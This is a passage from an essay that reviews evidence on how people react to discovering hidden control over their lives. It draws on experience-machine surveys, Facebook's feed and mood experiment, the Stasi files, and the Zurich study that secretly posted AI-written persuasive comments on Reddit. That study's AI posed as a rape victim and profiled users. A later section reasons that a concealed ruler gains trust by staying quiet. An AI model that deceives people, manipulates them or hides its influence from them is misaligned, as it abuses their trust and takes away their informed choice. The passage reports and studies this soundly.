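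The researchers then turned both alternatives, keeping control and giving it up, into lotteries with the same prizes and probabilities but no decision to make, and asked how much certain money each was worth. If players had cared only about money, they would have valued the two lotteries equally. On average, they valued the one that came from giving up control about 17% more, so they had been willing to accept a worse gamble in order to decide for themselves. David Owens, Zachary Grossman and Ryan Fackler (2014) found a similar premium when people could bet on their own answer to a quiz question or on a partner's. The average participant gave up 8% to 15% of expected earnings to stay in control.

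By this measure, a computer that doubled the clerk's income would more than make up for her lost control, but one whose decisions were only slightly better than hers would not. However, the players knowingly gave up one decision at a time, over small sums. Nobody has measured how much people value a decision that somebody else had already made for them in secret, and they may value control over a marriage differently from control over a bet.

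### Leaving a pleasant illusion

Philosophers have asked about a ruler with complete control over a person's experience. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they liked while they floated in a tank and believed it was all real. He expected people to refuse to plug in because they want to do things, not just feel as if they had.

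Felipe De Brigard reversed the question in "If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?" (2010). He asked students to imagine that a stranger tells them their whole life has been a computer program designed to give them pleasant experiences. The operators connected them by mistake. They can return to their real life, or stay in the machine and forget the conversation. This closely resembles learning that one has lived under a benevolent ruler. De Brigard varied what he told the students about their real life.

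| The real life | Stay in the machine | Leave |
|---|---|---|
| A prisoner in a maximum-security prison | 87% | 13% |
| Very different from the present one, with no details | 46% | 54% |
| A multimillionaire artist in Monaco | 50% | 50% |

Half refused to become rich artists in Monaco, which suggests that many people prefer the life they know, whether or not it is real. De Brigard thought the same preference might explain why people refuse to enter Nozick's machine. With about 24 students per version, the results could easily be off by twenty percentage points. They still suggest that an exposed ruler would divide people, and that reactions would depend heavily on what life without the ruler would be like, which few fictional rebels know.

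Dan Weijers (2014) objected that reversing the machine only reverses the bias, which now favours staying. He put a version of Nozick's original choice to about 250 students, and 84% preferred real life, though some gave reasons that the scenario had ruled out, such as the machine breaking down. When he asked what would be best for a stranger who had already spent half his time in a machine, answers split almost evenly. Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven (2018) found that 71% refused the machine but only about half refused a pill with similar effects.

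The answers depend heavily on details such as tanks and pills. They are also people's predictions about their own behavior, and the Amsterdam students showed how much people overestimate their own defiance. If the same error applies here, fewer than half would actually leave. A large minority might not even want to remember the stranger's visit.

### Facebook's invisible editor

Facebook's News Feed is closer to a real test. Software selects and orders the posts each user sees, partly to please the user and partly to keep them looking at advertisements. Motahhare Eslami and colleagues (2015) interviewed 40 users and found that 25 did not know this. Some had assumed that friends whose posts they no longer saw had been shutting them out.

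The researchers then showed the participants what the software had hidden. Those who hadn't known were surprised and angry, especially about missing posts from close friends and family, but by the end of the study most participants were content with the software's choices. Two to six months later, most were about as satisfied with Facebook as before. They used it more actively, felt more in control and tried to influence the software, as the clerk would be doing when she quietly sends her computer requests.

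Facebook had also experimented on its users. For a week in January 2012, Adam Kramer of Facebook and two academic colleagues hid some of the cheerful posts, or some of the gloomy ones, from the feeds of 689,003 people. Users who saw fewer cheerful posts wrote slightly gloomier ones themselves, though the effect was tiny. Users learned of this in June 2014, when journalists noticed the published study. Kramer said the team had wanted to examine the common worry that friends' happy posts make people feel left out, and he apologised for the anxiety the paper had caused.

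A privacy group complained to American regulators, and the journal's editor published an expression of concern. Blake Hallinan and colleagues (2020) read public comments on the affair and found reactions ranging from anger at being treated as laboratory animals to the view that it was no big deal. Meanwhile, Facebook's average daily users rose from 829 million in June 2014 to 864 million in September. New users abroad may have offset some departures. Users also could not find out whether they had been in the experiment, so many may have felt that it did not concern them.

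In a later scandal, people described stronger reactions than Facebook's user numbers show. In March 2018 the public learned that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained the data of up to 87 million Facebook users to influence voters. When the Pew Research Center surveyed American users that spring, 26% said they had deleted the app from their phone in the past year and 42% said they had taken a break of several weeks or more. Yet Facebook reported 185 million daily users in the United States and Canada in each of the first three quarters of 2018. The survey and the user numbers can both be right, since people who take a break can come back and people without the app can use a browser.

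Users who wanted to leave had to give up contact with friends who stayed. Leaving a city run by an exposed ruler would be harder still, so staying is a poor measure of approval in either case.

### Confession and exposure in AI use

On the Reddit forum r/changemyview, people post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to anyone who changes their mind. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted more than a thousand AI-written comments there. They did not tell the users, although the forum's rules required it. On some accounts, the AI posed as a rape victim or as a black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. For some comments, the software first guessed the user's age, sex and politics from their earlier posts.

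The group's moderators made this public in April 2025, after complaining to the university and asking it to stop publication. Many members were furious. Reddit banned the accounts and threatened legal action, the university formally warned the lead researcher, and the researchers decided not to publish. The researchers had defended the project as important enough to society to justify breaking the rules, but members evidently did not think it benefited them.

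The protest was effective partly because the members could complain to Reddit and the university, which both had power over the researchers, whereas nobody has power over a secret ruler. The accounts had earned more than a hundred deltas, each from somebody who said the argument had changed their view. No one seems to have asked these people whether they changed it back. Their answers would show whether exposure undoes the steering or only damages the reputation of whoever did it. The hot chocolate experiment suggests that it only damages their reputation.

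"The Transparency Dilemma", by Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann (2025), compares confession with exposure more directly. In 13 experiments, people trusted someone who admitted using artificial intelligence (AI) less than someone who said nothing about it. For example, students' trust in a professor fell by about 16% when he disclosed that AI had helped with the grading. Trust fell further when someone else exposed the use. Schilke and Reimann attribute the loss to a belief that such work is less legitimate. By contrast, tenants may have rewarded the open landlord because they already considered setting a default acceptable.

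These results give a calculating ruler a reason to keep quiet. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that confessing lowers trust by 15 points and being exposed lowers it by 30. If the chance of exposure is below one half, keeping quiet loses less trust on average. The chance of exposure grows over time, so the ruler should confess early if it expects to govern for a century, but might not if it expects to govern for a decade. Most of the experiments used short scenarios about a single piece of work, so we can't tell from them how much trust a ruler would have left after twenty years.

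### The Stasi files

The East German secret police, the Stasi, interfered in people's lives far more than any landlord or website. From the 1970s its officers secretly ruined dissidents' careers, friendships and marriages, a method they called *Zersetzung*, or decomposition. The Stasi's methods resemble those of the clerk's computer, but it did not act for the good of the people it targeted, even though it claimed to be protecting socialism.

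East German citizens did occupy Stasi offices, beginning in Erfurt in December 1989, and on 15 January 1990 a crowd broke into the Berlin headquarters. By then the ruling party had lost control and the Berlin Wall was open, which fits the prediction that people resist what might still change. Most had known for decades that the Stasi existed, though the details were secret. Many of the occupiers also wanted to stop officers from burning the files, whereas the clerk destroys the computer and presumably its records.

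From January 1992 anyone could ask to read their own Stasi file. No wave of revenge killings followed, though some politicians had warned of murders once people learned who had betrayed them. People confronted informers, ended friendships and lost trust in relatives. Vera Wollenberger, a dissident who had become a member of parliament, discovered that her husband had informed on her and divorced him.

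In "Why People Choose Deliberate Ignorance in Times of Societal Transformation", the psychologist Ralph Hertwig and the historian Dagmar Ellerbrock (2022) estimated that more than half of those who believed the Stasi had a file on them had not asked to see it. People who had made this choice commonly told them that the information no longer mattered, or that the file might show that family members, friends or colleagues had been informers. Those who feared finding informers were protecting the relationships they still had, rather than accepting the Stasi or simply being indifferent.

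The clerk would have a similar reason to leave her file unopened, since it records how she came to marry her husband. The people who declined to read their files were willing to answer questions about it, so the sample probably misses those who had stopped thinking about the matter altogether. They also could not read their files until the regime had gone. If the Stasi had still been in power, they might have learned something they needed to know from a file.

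### No real case has all the features

None of the real cases combines clear benefits, control over most of life and secrecy. People's words also differed from their actions, in ways that varied from case to case.

| Case | What was missing | What people said | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic saving | Wide control, and most of the secrecy | Many students disliked the government doing it | Most real employees stayed in |
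| Facebook's feed | Wide control | Users were angry, then mostly satisfied | They stayed and adjusted their use |
| Facebook's mood experiment | Clear benefit and wide control | Some were outraged and some shrugged | A few complained formally, and total use grew |
| Zurich's comments on Reddit | Clear benefit and wide control | Members were furious | Moderators complained and the researchers gave way |
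| The Stasi | Benefit to its targets | Politicians feared revenge | Some broke off relationships and many did not read their files |

No one can predict what people would do by adding these cases together, because the features may change one another's effects. Wide control might make people angrier than Facebook's users were, or it might lead them to give up and persuade themselves that they liked it, as Laurin's smokers seem to have done. A real benefit might soften the anger, but if the benefit is the clerk's good marriage, it is also what she has most reason to be angry about.
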